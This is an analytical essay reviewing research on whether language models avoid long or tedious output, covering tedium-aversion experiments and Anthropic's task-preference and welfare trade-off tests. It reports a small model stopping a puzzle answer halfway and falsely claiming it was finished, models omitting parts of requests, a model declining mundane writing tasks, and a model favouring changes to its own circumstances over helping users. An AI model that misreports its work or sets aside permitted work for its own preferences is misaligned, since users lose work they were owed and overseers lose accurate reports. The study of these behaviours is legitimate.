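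A single answer can also combine errors and early stopping. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, at the seven-disk puzzle, which needs 127 moves. The first 22 moves were correct and the 23rd was illegal. After 40 more lines, many of them invalid, the model stopped about halfway through the requested list and declared that all the disks had reached the last peg. Judged by length alone, it cut the job short, but it had lost track of the disks long before it stopped. One transcript can't show how common this is, but it illustrates why researchers should record both how much of a long output a model delivers and where the output first goes wrong.

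### Why a model might lean towards short or long output

Long reasoning costs money and time, so some training methods favour shorter reasoning, as Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, note. To see what a length penalty could do, suppose that a model in reinforcement learning receives

reward = *C* − *α* × *L*,

where *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the length in thousands of tokens, and *α* (alpha) is the price of length. Let *α* be 0.02, and ignore the written reasoning. A correct ten-disk list of about 10,000 tokens then earns 0.8, a wrong list of the same length earns −0.2, and a very short refusal earns almost nothing either way. Attempting the list pays only if the model has at least a 20% chance of getting it right. For eight disks, the threshold is about 5%. For 15 disks, the penalty is about 6.6, so the attempt never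 pays, even for a model certain to succeed.

Training of this kind could teach a model to write more as puzzles get harder, then to stop early when success becomes unlikely. That would match what Shojaee and colleagues saw near the point of collapse. The model would be unwilling to continue because it was probably unable to succeed, so neither explanation would be enough on its own. None of the puzzle studies shows that developers trained these models this way.

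Human raters may instead push models towards longer answers. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between answers and then use it to train the chat model. If raters tend to pick longer answers, perhaps because those look more thorough, the chat model will learn to write more. Training with DeBERTa, the reward model that favours wordy answers, would teach a chat model to do this.

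Other evidence counts against a general tendency to minimise effort. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that these models tend to reason for too long on simple problems and too little on complex ones. Some keep reasoning even when instructed to answer directly. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) likewise finds that they have trouble stopping at the right moment. Models also do not always produce less output when they fail. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what characters in a story believe, and on the hardest set the errors clustered among extremely long responses.

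Developers' effort settings also change how much a model writes. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that the highest setting could cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every setting. More effort didn't always help. On 89 computer-terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved five at "xhigh" that it failed at "high", but failed eight that it solved at "high", although chance may explain this because each task ran only once per setting. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it cost 4.58 times as much in total with reasoning off as at low effort, and made an average of 21.5 model calls rather than 5.4.

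A preference test run at a single effort setting may therefore give a misleading estimate of how much a model avoids long output. The same study found that models can't reliably choose the right effort level from a task description. If they are also bad at judging how much output a task will need, their choices between tasks may not reflect the actual difference in length.

### Shorter reasoning may only mean stopping sooner

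Carlon and colleagues compared effort settings in gpt-oss, two OpenAI models, on multiple-choice exam questions. They let a low- or medium-effort run finish its reasoning, then cut off a high-effort run on the same question after the same number of tokens and checked which answer the model favoured at that point. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate.

When the researchers compared runs at 512 tokens, lower effort had an advantage mostly because those runs had finished and settled on an answer, while the high-effort runs were usually still working. This advantage does not establish that lower effort makes better use of each token. Among pairs in which neither run had finished, the differences were smaller and mixed. High effort could also end up more accurate if allowed to finish. A short trace may therefore show only when the model stopped, not how well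 it had been reasoning.

Stopping early can also make a model look less able than it is. Qwen3-14B got 50.4% of one set of questions right with no reasoning, 60.0% when the researchers stopped it at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.8% when it finished on its own. In the puzzles, too, shorter reasoning near the point of collapse might be a cause of the wrong answers as well as a response to difficulty. Raising the stakes on the same puzzle might help show whether a model was holding back, since it could then do better if it was.

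Telling a model how long to reason has little effect. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that asked for concise reasoning and announced a token limit. The prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12 to 17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median length on graduate-level science questions only from about 3,740 to 3,925. Only 1.9% of runs on those questions stayed within the 512-token limit. A prompt that offers a choice between writing 80 items and writing 160 can therefore specify the length of the list, but researchers have to count the tokens to know how much the model actually wrote.

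## Choosing between a short and a long version of the same task

To test the effect of output length directly, Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between a short version of a task and one twice as long, then do the version they chose. Both versions involve the same kind of work, so the model is choosing only how much to do. Their main result is tedium aversion, meaning that at the same output length, models usually pick the short version more often for repetitive work than for creative work.

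### Six tasks at five sizes

Three of the tasks are repetitive: converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, alphabetizing words, and converting numbers to Roman numerals. The other three are creative: writing clues in the style of the New York Times crossword, inventing joke expansions for real acronyms (NASA becomes "Never Actually Starts Anything"), and writing one-sentence metaphors for abstract nouns such as "regret". The researchers looked for tasks in which every item requires about the same amount of output and the fiftieth item is the same kind of work as the fifth. A business report would not qualify, because doubling its length changes what kind of report it is.

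Each trial offered a choice between *n* and 2*n* items. For five of the six tasks, the choices were 5 or 10 items, 10 or 20, 20 or 40, 40 or 80, and 80 or 160. A metaphor takes more text than a converted temperature, so the metaphor choices were smaller, from 1 or 2 up to 16 or 32. Each model received every choice 30 times, with the short version randomly placed first or second, for a total of 150 trials per task and 900 per model.

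The prompt tells the model not to show any working. It also gives the number of items in each version and lists them all. This avoids a problem in the human experiments, where many people never noticed which option was harder. The prompt doesn't give the number of tokens, so the model has to estimate it from the lists.

### From choices to a tedium gap

For each model and task, the researchers fit a curve:

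P(chose shorter) = σ(*a* + *b* × log₂ *T*).

*T* is the average number of tokens that the model produced for the shorter version at a given size, including any written reasoning. The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry rule. Each time *T* doubles, log₂ *T* goes up by 1, so *b* is the change in log-odds for each doubling of length. The model picks the shorter version equally often at every size if *b* is zero, and more often as the lists grow if *b* is positive. Changing *a* moves the whole curve up or down.

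If the short version of a task takes about *T* tokens, the long version takes about 2*T*, so choosing it adds roughly *T* tokens of output. The study matches tasks on this difference. The two options in a single trial never have equal length, but the researchers can compare the choice between versions of a tedious task with the same choice for a creative task that has the same *T*.

Each curve is summarized by its average height over a range of lengths (the area under the curve divided by the width of the range). The range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the model's own token counts. The gap, Δ, is the tedious average minus the creative average. A positive gap means tedium aversion.

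Suppose a hypothetical model's range runs from 32 to 512 tokens, so log₂ *T* runs from 5 to 9. It has *a* = −6 and *b* = 1 on a tedious task, and *a* = −4 and *b* = 0.5 on a creative one.

| Tokens in the shorter version | Chooses shorter, tedious task | Chooses shorter, creative task |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27% | 18% |
| 64 | 50% | 27% |
| 128 | 73% | 38% |
| 256 | 88% | 50% |
| 512 | 95% | 62% |

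The average height of a curve over this range is

[ln(1 + e^(*a* + 9*b*)) − ln(1 + e^(*a* + 5*b*))] / 4*b*.

This gives 0.684 for the tedious task and 0.386 for the creative one, so the gap is 0.298, or about 30 percentage points.

The invented model avoids length to some extent in both tasks, since both columns rise. The gap between the columns doesn't measure this shared tendency. A model that picked the shorter version 95% of the time for tedious tasks and 65% for creative ones would have a gap of 30 points. A model with rates of 35% and 5% would have the same gap, even though it mostly picks the longer version for both kinds of task. Readers need the raw rates to find out whether models tend to avoid long output in general. Wang and colleagues plot the fitted curves for every model and task but don't tabulate the rates behind them.

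### More capable models show a larger gap

The gap tends to be larger in more capable models. The researchers measure capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines benchmark scores. Their models range from 12 to 57 on it. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between capability and the gap is 0.83 (*p* = 0.01). Among the nine that ran without reasoning, it is 0.58 (*p* = 0.10), which could easily be due to chance. The rank correlation for that group, which ignores the size of the differences between models, is only 0.28. The other two models, GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.4, adapt how much they reason and are too few to calculate a meaningful correlation.

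The result also depends a good deal on Google's three Gemini models. The overall trend is weakest when the researchers leave them out, with a correlation of 0.49 (*p* = 0.05) and a rank correlation of 0.40 (*p* = 0.11) among the other 17 models. Wang and colleagues still call this a clear trend, which seems too strong.

The correlation stayed positive when the analysis was repeated with each of six other measures, including chat ratings, a science test and each model's release date. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 for the reasoning models and from 0.32 to 0.78 for the others. The two highest figures are based on only six and seven models.

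Among reasoning models, the gap grows because more capable models choose the short version of tedious tasks and the long version of creative tasks more often. Among models without reasoning, most of the growth comes from tedious tasks. The overall trend surprised the researchers, because training teaches reasoning models to write more.

Position bias may account for part of it. In the other two experiments, the researchers estimate this bias and remove it from the ratings, but the tedium formula has no term for it. Even with random order, a strong bias pulls choice rates toward 50%, which would shrink the gap. Suppose a model with no position bias would choose the short version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% for creative ones. With a bias of 417 Elo points, the average for non-reasoning models on the GDPval jobs, the 80% would fall to about 62%, and the gap would shrink from 30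 points to 12. With a bias of 101 Elo points, the average for reasoning models, the gap would be 28 points.

If weaker models have stronger position biases in the tedium tasks too, they will show smaller gaps even if their underlying aversion is the same. This probably can't explain the whole trend, because Sonnet 4.5 is one of the more capable non-reasoning models and had one of the strongest biases on the GDPval jobs. The researchers have released the models' responses, so adding a position term to the fit would be an easy check.

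### What matching the length rules out

Wang and colleagues argue that token saving can't explain the gap. A model that chose only to save tokens would choose the short version equally often for 200 tokens of Roman numerals and 200 tokens of metaphors, so the gap would be zero. In the simple choice model, the tedious and creative curves coincide if λ is the same for all work. A gap means that λ depends on the kind of work, or that the items themselves make an option better or worse.

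This is a good argument against pure effort minimisation, and the creative tasks strengthen it. Among reasoning models, the more capable ones choose the longer creative version more often, which a preference for saving tokens would not explain.

One interpretation is that each item has its own value to the model, perhaps slightly negative for a converted temperature and slightly positive for a metaphor. A list twice as long would then be twice as bad or twice as good. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a small forum study of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, comes close to testing this. Using 12 tasks, it compared single tasks with each other and pairs of tasks with each other. It never compared a single task with a pair, so the comparisons don't show whether adding a task makes an option better or worse.

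The argument from matched length assumes that a habit of saving tokens would apply evenly to all kinds of work, but training may not produce such an even habit. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* trained models with a penalty on length and recorded which of two equivalent phrasings they used afterwards. When the length penalty was the only restraint, every run settled entirely on the shorter phrasing. Adding a second penalty, on departures from the model's original behaviour, made the shift more gradual. The habit spread reliably to closely related constructions that the training had not covered, but it spread to only one of four more distant constructions, and only without the second penalty.

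That experiment tested small choices of wording, so it is only suggestive evidence about choices between tasks. But it shows that a learned preference for brevity can stay largely limited to material like that on which the model learned it. If a developer penalised length mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, the model might learn to keep conversions and sorted lists short but still write at length about metaphors. Comparing tedious and creative tasks at the same length wouldn't rule this out. The model would still have a stable tendency to choose some tasks over others, which is all that Wang and colleagues mean by a preference, but that tendency would have begun as a way to save tokens.

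The researchers think the aversion is emergent, meaning that the aims of training do not easily explain it. Many customers want models for tedious work, and training often rewards models for doing it. This gives reason to doubt that any company set out to create the aversion, but training could still have produced it, for example as a side effect of a length penalty. The researchers could not test when the aversion appears because they had no access to base models, which have learned to continue text but have not gone through the later stages of training.

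### Fear of mistakes and unfinished lists

A longer list of conversions gives a model more chances to make a mistake, whereas a metaphor has no single right answer. If a model converts each Roman numeral correctly 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of completing a list of 80 without a mistake and a 20% chance for a list of 160. The instruction not to show any working may make mistakes more likely, especially for models without hidden reasoning. A model that learned to avoid errors might therefore choose short lists even if it had no aversion to tedium.

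Sorting is probably the riskiest of the three, because the place of each word depends on the others. *SortBench* (2025), a test of how well language models sort lists, found that scores fell as lists grew, for every model and type of list. With longer lists, the models sorted less accurately, strayed further from the original items, and more often gave output in an invalid format. The differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance for lists of up to eight items, but a gap appeared at 16. The models are now old, but two of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek R1, were also used in the tedium experiment, where lists had up to 160 words.

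The gap grows as models become more capable, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. If mistakes drove the gap, it should shrink as models improve, because more capable models presumably make fewer mistakes on such lists. However, more capable models might be better at anticipating mistakes, just as people with higher IQs may avoid hard options more because they notice the difference in difficulty sooner.

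Kool and colleagues tested fear of error in people by checking whether their choices were related to their mistakes. Wang and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the tedium tasks, but anyone could now score all three of the repetitive ones by running a short program on the released responses. The scores would show how well models did on the versions they chose. To learn how models would have done on the versions they turned down, a researcher would have to assign both versions to every model and score the results.

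The study also gives no completion rates. Choosing to write 160 crossword clues doesn't take much work if the model then stops after 40. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem. The models it tested all wrote long, detailed answers when the prompt asked for detail, but in the standard setting they often ignored length instructions and left out parts of the request.

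Wang and colleagues say that no reasoning model ran out of its 16,384-token allowance. Models without reasoning had 4,096 tokens, or about 25 per item for a list of 160, which is probably enough. Neither figure shows whether models stopped early without reaching the limit. Early stopping could also distort the gap, because it lowers *T*. If models cut tedious lists short more often than creative ones, some tedious choices would appear to involve less output than the prompt specified.

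### Item counts and effort

Tasks matched on tokens can still differ in the number of items, which is the number given in the prompt. Suppose a temperature takes 5 tokens and a metaphor takes 30. A short version of 240 tokens then contains 48 temperatures or 8 metaphors, and a long version of 480 tokens contains 96 or 16. A model that avoids long lists, whatever the items are, will choose the short version more often for temperatures, which will look like an aversion to tedium.

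This problem should be smaller for crossword clues and acronyms, which come in the same quantities as the repetitive tasks. They also help test whether length aversion explains a model's choices. For a model without written reasoning, 80 clues probably take more tokens than 80 temperatures. Such a model should choose the short version more often for clues if it is avoiding tokens, and equally often for both tasks if it is avoiding items. If it chooses the short version more often for temperatures, neither kind of length aversion can explain the difference. The trials already include these comparisons, but the researchers present the results by token count.

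Tokens may also be a poor measure of effort. For a model that reasons before answering, *T* includes the reasoning, some of which may go into deciding between A and B. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that the total also depends on the model's effort setting, so the same 80 words could have a very different *T* at each setting, even though they are no harder to sort. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that token counts may not capture whatever makes a task demanding for a model, but they know of no better proxy.

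### The longer list may look more helpful

A model may choose the long version of a creative task because it seems more useful. Twice as many jokes or crossword clues gives a reader more to enjoy and choose from. It's harder to see who would benefit from another 80 random temperatures, and the prompt doesn't mention anyone who needs them. This explanation is plausible because, when the same models chose between questions in the same study, they favoured those that allowed a very helpful answer by 204 Elo points over those that allowed little help.

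Such a model's preference would be about serving its user, not about tedium. To separate the two, researchers could tell the model who will use the list, or that nobody will. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, later reused the forced choice with a stated beneficiary. They treated tedium as something to control for because they regard it as the largest known preference in this literature. The original study doesn't directly support that ranking, because it measures tedium aversion in percentage points and its other preferences in Elo points.

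### Could answer length explain the taste for leisure?

In a second experiment, models chose between two questions in the style of the website Quora and answered the one they picked. The researchers selected 180 real questions, 20 in each of nine categories, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. They added 20 questions they call "leisure" questions. To make these, they first told each model 20 times to write about anything it wanted. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 336 of the 400 resulting essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. Llama also wrote casual questions that could have prompted such essays, including one about what makes fungi so special.

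All 20 models then saw 900 pairs of questions from different categories. Leisure questions had the highest Elo rating for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. Concept explanation and troubleshooting came next, while product recommendations and ethical judgments had strongly negative ratings for every model. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart, enough for the top one to be chosen 97% of the time.

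Answer length might contribute to this ranking, but the direction of its effect is unclear. Models wrote much longer texts in the free essays than in their answers to questions, and the leisure questions are meant to bring out something like the essays. If leisure answers are also longer, a tendency to minimise effort would push models away from leisure questions, so choosing them anyway would be stronger evidence that models prefer the content. But if training taught a model to favour long answers, it could choose leisure questions for the length of their answers alone. Leisure answers could also be shorter, because a reflection on silence may take less text than step-by-step instructions for repairing a computer.

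Wang and colleagues report average answer length for each model but not for each category of question. They had a rough measure of effort, since Gemini 2.0 Flash had labelled the candidate questions as low, medium or high effort. They later used an expanded set of 514 questions to estimate the separate effects of 15 features, which did not include effort or answer length.

This omission also affects their finding of "covert sycophancy". Models strongly avoided questions where the asker might not welcome an honest answer, and this trait lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points. The researchers think that today's models have learned to avoid such questions instead of flattering the user. That may be right, but telling someone an unwelcome truth tactfully can also take more words, so the models may partly be avoiding longer answers. Including answer length in the analysis could help estimate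 how much of the 310 points length explains.

The model's competence could also affect its choice. Reflections on memory or attention are hard to get wrong, but a good product recommendation may depend on current facts that it lacks.

More capable models also made more coherent choices. They produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers question A to B, B to C and C to A (the correlation with capability is −0.67). Coherence is evidence of a stable preference but weak evidence of what that preference is for, because a model that always picked the question with the shorter expected answer would never produce a cycle.

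The free-time sessions give some evidence against a general preference for doing less. The researchers gave each model a computer terminal, web access and a command that ended the session, and told it to do whatever it liked for up to ten turns. More capable models used more turns and made more tool calls (correlations of 0.66 and 0.65), although they could have stopped at once. Competence explains part of this difference, because weaker models often got confused by the tools and quit early.

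### What the 300-token limit does to the occupational tasks

The third experiment used 180 professional jobs from GDPval, 20 from each of nine industries, and 720 pairs per model. Jobs in professional, scientific and technical services had the highest ratings, and those in real estate had the lowest. Retail and finance also had negative ratings. The models' rankings were less similar for industries than for question categories, with median rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.79.

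The models couldn't see the 300-token limit, so it should not have changed their choices. But explaining those choices requires knowing how long each job would have been and how well the model would have done it, and the truncated replies don't show either. If real estate jobs call for longer documents than technical ones, a tendency to minimise effort could produce the observed ranking. To test this, researchers would need to run the jobs to completion, at least on a few models, and compare the ratings with the finished lengths.

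If the 300-token limit includes reasoning, a reasoning model could reach it before writing A or B, and the results would then be missing the pairs that took the most thought. The paper doesn't say whether the limit includes reasoning or how many choices are missing.

The prompt also makes the choice less consequential than in the tedium experiment. The researchers tell the model that it will receive one of two jobs and ask which it would prefer before they assign one. The model must then start on the job it picked, but the wording leaves some doubt about whether its answer determines which job it gets. The researchers add that some jobs have reference files, which the model would receive later, and tell it to begin without them. A model may favour jobs it can start from the description alone, which would be a competence confound.

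The missing files are also relevant to evaluation awareness. Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, but Wang and colleagues think this matters less in their study because no choice is obviously right and the models have to do the work they choose. Their argument is reasonable for a list of 80 temperatures but weaker for a professional job without its files, because a model can tell that nobody could finish the job as given.

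Models might also favour the jobs they are good at. More capable models rate software development more highly, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.68 across the six additional capability measures. If coding skill were the reason, the correlation should be strongest with the coding index. That correlation is 0.47, lower than with two of the more general measures, so the pattern gives little specific support to this explanation.

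## Rating tasks against doing nothing

In the tedium experiment, even the shorter option was real work. Anthropic has also run tests in which a model can choose to do nothing, and it publishes the results in its system cards, the test reports it releases with new models. Doing nothing takes almost no output, so a model that only minimised effort would choose it every time.

### Setting doing nothing at zero

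To test Claude Opus 4's preferences in 2025, Anthropic used a synthetic set of tasks that differed in difficulty (easy, medium or hard), likely impact (positive, neutral or negative), topic and type. It added "free choice" tasks, such as "Do anything you like", and opt-outs, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction". The model saw two tasks at a time and had to complete the one it preferred. Over 75 rounds of comparison, a task's Elo rating rose when the model chose it and fell when the model chose the alternative. Anthropic set the average rating of the opt-outs to zero, so a positive rating means the model tends to pick that task over doing nothing.

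Ratings were below zero for 87.2% of the harmful tasks and 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. They were above zero for 90% of the positive and neutral tasks combined. Opus 4 weakly preferred easier tasks and showed no consistent preference for any topic or type of task. Anthropic's account of the experiment doesn't give the number of tasks or a coefficient for difficulty.

The model also preferred free-choice tasks to ordinary ones, which Anthropic suggests may mean that it values autonomy. But a model can satisfy "Respond however you wish" with one word, so a model that minimises effort would prefer these tasks too. In Wang and colleagues' free essays, models wrote at length when they could write anything, which is evidence against the effort explanation.

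### What a positive rating implies

The simple choice model shows what a rating above zero can establish. If doing nothing has a value of zero and needs no output, then

rating of a task = value of the task − λ × (its output in thousands of tokens).

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a report takes 2,000 tokens, so its length lowers its rating by 1 point. If the report's rating is +0.3, its value apart from length is 1.3. If its rating is −0.3, that value is 0.7, and the model would still choose the report over doing nothing if the report were short enough. When λ is positive, as here, a positive rating is good evidence that the model values the task, but a negative rating may only mean that the task is long. This may explain why some positive-impact tasks fell below zero. If λ is negative, a task can rise above zero because the model favours long answers.

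Length is a poor explanation for the low ratings of harmful tasks. A model that expected to refuse a harmful task would need about as little output as it would for doing nothing. If it were minimising effort, it would rate harmful tasks near zero and long harmless tasks far lower, but Opus 4 rated the harmful tasks lowest.

This confound depends on the model expecting to do the task it picks. Choosing to write a poem takes as little output as choosing to do nothing, so if the test ends there, a model that minimises effort has no reason to avoid the poem. At most, a habit of avoiding long tasks might carry over to descriptions of them. Anthropic told Opus 4 to complete the task it chose, so choosing a longer task should have meant writing more. But Anthropic doesn't report how long the answers were or whether the model finished them, so the model could have picked an ambitious project and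 written only a few lines.

A model may also avoid doing nothing for reasons unrelated to output. People sometimes prefer mental work to idleness, probably because idleness is boring. Models have a different reason. Developers train them to help, and the prompt asks for a completed task, so "do nothing" may look like a failure to follow instructions. Anthropic's zero is also an average over opt-outs with different meanings, since a model might be willing to do nothing for a turn but not to end the interaction.

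### Harder tasks become more popular

By April 2026, when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the lean towards easy tasks had reversed. Anthropic used 3,600 tasks written by a language model and filtered for realism, 3,170 of them based on common real uses such as coding and writing. The other 430 covered unusual topics and included harmful tasks and "high-agency" ones, which let the model explore topics it chose. The model again had to complete the task it preferred from each pair.

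The ratings came from 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs tasks with similar win-loss records. If every task appeared once per round, the model made 90,000 choices, covering at most 1.4% of the roughly 6.5 million possible pairs. Another language model scored each task on seven properties, including difficulty, helpfulness, harmlessness and agency.

Harmlessness, helpfulness and difficulty predicted the ratings best. Mythos Preview's ratings had the strongest positive correlation with difficulty of any model tested, and it was the only model with a statistically significant positive correlation with agency. Anthropic gives both coefficients in a chart but not in the text. Anthropic says the correlation with difficulty appears to grow as models become more capable, and interprets this as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones.

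This doesn't prove that Claude models came to like harder work between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, because Anthropic changed the tasks and the way it measured difficulty as well as the model. The trend among models that took the same test is better evidence.

Hard tasks can have short answers and easy tasks long ones, so Opus 4's preference for easy tasks could reflect an aversion to long answers, an aversion to failure, or neither. Anthropic's difficulty scale for the Mythos Preview test also partly measures length. A score of 0 means a lookup or a one-word answer and a score of 10 means research-level work, so the easiest tasks are short by definition. If the harder tasks in the set also take more output, Mythos Preview often chose to write more. That would count against effort minimisation, but a preference for long answers would produce the same correlation between difficulty and choice.

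A follow-up experiment has the same problem. Mythos Preview gave high ratings to constructing new languages, and Anthropic found that reducing such a task to a simple vocabulary list made it much less appealing. The simpler task requires less invention, but probably also less text.

One of Anthropic's examples is easier to interpret. The model chose to develop an art experience about an animal's senses over designing a cheap water filter. It described the art as "genuinely captivating", although it thought the filter was more useful. Both tasks call for a design document, probably of similar length, so output length is unlikely to explain the choice. But this is only one pair, and the model's explanation may not be accurate.

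### Did it matter that the model had to do the work?

Anthropic also tried several other prompts on Mythos Preview. A casual version didn't ask the model to complete the task it chose. Another described a shared queue in which other agents would do the remaining tasks. Three more asked it to complete the task that seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. Excluding the "helpful" version, ratings from different prompts had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89. The helpfulness ratings correlated at only 0.48 with the preference ratings, so the model wasn't simply choosing whatever it judged most useful.

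Removing the instruction to do the work therefore left the ranking largely unchanged. This may be because output length has little effect on the model's choices. But the model may also choose the same way whether or not it will have to do the work, in which case the instruction adds little to the test. Harmful tasks could also raise the correlations, because a model that ranks them last under every prompt will seem consistent even if it reorders the rest.

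Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, tested two earlier versions of Mythos Preview and compared the tasks that the model said it preferred with those it chose to perform. According to a summary that Anthropic published in the same card, the stated preferences only weakly predicted the choices among harmless tasks. The model tended to say that it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

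An aversion to output could explain this gap, because a model can claim to like complex work without writing more, but has to write more if it chooses that work. The gap could also come from the model expecting to do complex work badly, or from a habit of giving interesting answers about itself. The summary doesn't give output lengths, which would help distinguish these explanations. The result is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own finding that the model favours difficult tasks it has to complete. However, the tasks and model versions were different, and Anthropic's correlation also includes harmful tasks. If those were easier than average, the model's aversion to harm would have made its preference for difficulty look stronger.

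Eleos also ran a test that handles length better. Mythos Preview had said it was reluctant to write insincere, upbeat corporate prose, though it would do so without protest if instructed. Eleos then told it that the user didn't care whether the task got done. The model declined many of the corporate writing tasks but not other mundane tasks. A model that only wanted to minimise effort would have declined both kinds, since the user didn't mind if either went undone. The other mundane tasks act as a control, though the comparison would be stronger if Eleos had matched their lengths to those of the corporate writing tasks.

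### Changing one property at a time

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports another 50-round tournament with 3,600 tasks and improves the design by adding a more controlled test. Anthropic generated families of tasks that differed in one property, such as difficulty or benefit, and held the others fixed. It then measured how often each version beat a fixed set of reference tasks. This addresses the possibility that a preference about difficulty is really about harm.

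Sonnet 5 strongly avoided harmful tasks and favoured beneficial, high-stakes ones. Its preference for difficulty followed an inverted U, meaning it chose tasks of middling difficulty most often. Anthropic suggests that the easiest tasks are boring and the hardest are intractable. A model may avoid intractable tasks because it expects to fail, so competence is a confound here. A single correlation coefficient can't describe this curve. The same model could appear to like hard tasks, dislike them or have no preference, depending on which difficulties a test includes.

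Anthropic doesn't mention output length among the properties it varied or held fixed. Harder versions of a task may therefore also require longer answers, in which case an inverted U could mean that the model prefers answers of moderate length. Adding length to the properties would be a small change to this design and would test effort minimisation directly.

| | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) |
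|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Number not given | 3,600 | 3,600, plus families that vary one property |
| Rounds | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Opt-out set at zero | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Model told to complete its choice | Yes | Yes, except in the casual prompt | Not stated |
| Difficulty | Weak lean towards easier tasks | Positive correlation | Middling difficulty wins most often |

The two later tests apparently have no zero point. Their ratings show which tasks a model prefers to others, but not which ones it prefers to doing nothing. A model that would rather do nothing than any of the 3,600 tasks could produce the same ranking as one that likes them all.

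### Trading help for better conditions

The later cards also include choices between situations instead of tasks. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview which changes to its own circumstances it would like, then had it choose between each change and a case of being helpful or avoiding harm. In the standard version, which mentions Anthropic's model welfare team, the model chose the change over saving a user several hours of work 83% of the time, but over avoiding a minor harm, such as a user receiving an insult, 12% of the time.

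The model doesn't carry out either option, so unequal output can't explain these figures. The price of that is a purely stated preference, with no consequences for the model. The answers were consistent, with Mythos Preview departing from its own majority answer only 8% of the time when Anthropic reworded or reordered the options. They still depended on the framing. Without any mention of the welfare team, the 83% fell to 59%. (Elsewhere in the same passage, Anthropic gives the standard figure as 91%, apparently having swapped it with the result for a prompt that warns the model that training may lead it to undervalue its welfare.)

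When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Sonnet 5, it noted another difficulty. Models often justify a change in their circumstances by its benefits to users, so choosing the change may be another way of choosing to help. Sonnet 5 gave this kind of reason much less often than other recent models, and excluding the answers where it did barely affected its ranking of the changes.

The ability to end interactions was, on average, one of the least popular changes among the five models in the Mythos Preview comparison. Their average rate of choosing it over minor helpfulness was only 23%. This is a little surprising, because Mythos Preview complained in interviews that it had no way to end conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

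### One task or two

The forum study of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also tested whether a model's attitude to doing nothing changes when the alternative is more work. It used the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated tasks that Anthropic had published for Opus 4, plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The first experiment compared single tasks, and the second compared sequences, such as writing a poem and then designing a sea creature. The study fitted Bradley–Terry ratings, with "Do nothing" set at zero.

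The sum of two tasks' ratings predicted the rating of the sequence fairly well, except that Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. This at first looks like effort minimisation, where writing one poem is worth the effort but writing two is not.

The arithmetic doesn't support that if each token lowers the rating by the same amount. Suppose a poem has a value of 1 and a length penalty of 0.6, so its rating is 0.4. Two such poems have a value of 2 and a penalty of 1.2, so their rating is 0.8. If one poem beats doing nothing, two should beat it by more. To get Haiku's result, the penalty has to grow faster than the length, or the value has to grow more slowly than the length. If the penalty grows with the square of the length, two poems have a penalty of 2.4 and a rating of −0.4. If the penalty stays proportional to length but the second poem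 adds only 0.1 to the value, the rating is −0.1.

The study also asked Haiku only which option it wanted to work on and didn't require it to write what it chose, so any effect of effort would have to come from the descriptions. The result is therefore weak evidence about real output, as are the positive ratings for single tasks.

Another possibility is that only the rating of doing nothing changed. Because Bradley–Terry ratings are relative, every sequence would fall below zero if "do nothing" became more attractive in the second experiment, even if the sequences were as attractive to Haiku as before. That would also explain why only one option was out of line. The published summary doesn't specify whether doing nothing appeared alone in that experiment or as part of a sequence. If it was part of a sequence, such as "do nothing, then write a poem," Haiku may have interpreted that odd instruction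 differently from a plain opt-out.

The response format may also have had an effect. For single tasks, the study used both free text, in which the models could explain themselves, and a structured format that forced them to pick an option. For sequences, it used only the structured format. In free text, a model could refuse both options, and the two models often did so when both options were harmful. Ratings for single tasks differed in size between the formats, sometimes substantially, but each task stayed on the same side of zero. The format alone therefore probably didn't cause the reversal, though it might have done so in combination with the longer and more complicated options.

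A cleaner test would ask the model to choose between writing one poem and writing two, and between each of these and doing nothing, using the same format for every choice. The model would then have to write whatever it chose.

### Leaving a conversation

A model that can end a conversation can opt out at every turn. Anthropic gave Opus 4 this ability in conversations with 850 simulated users in 18 categories, played by another Claude model, and counted how often it left before the seventh turn. Opus 4 most often left conversations about harmful content, privacy violations and sexual content. It was least likely to leave when the user wanted help with code, legal advice or an explanation of a concept.

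A model that preferred to write less would probably show roughly the opposite pattern, since code and legal advice usually need long replies, while a harmful request can be turned down in a sentence. Anthropic doesn't report the lengths, but a preference for short output is unlikely to explain the results. The results also don't show that the model dislikes harmful requests, because a model trained to decline them may treat doing nothing as another way to decline.

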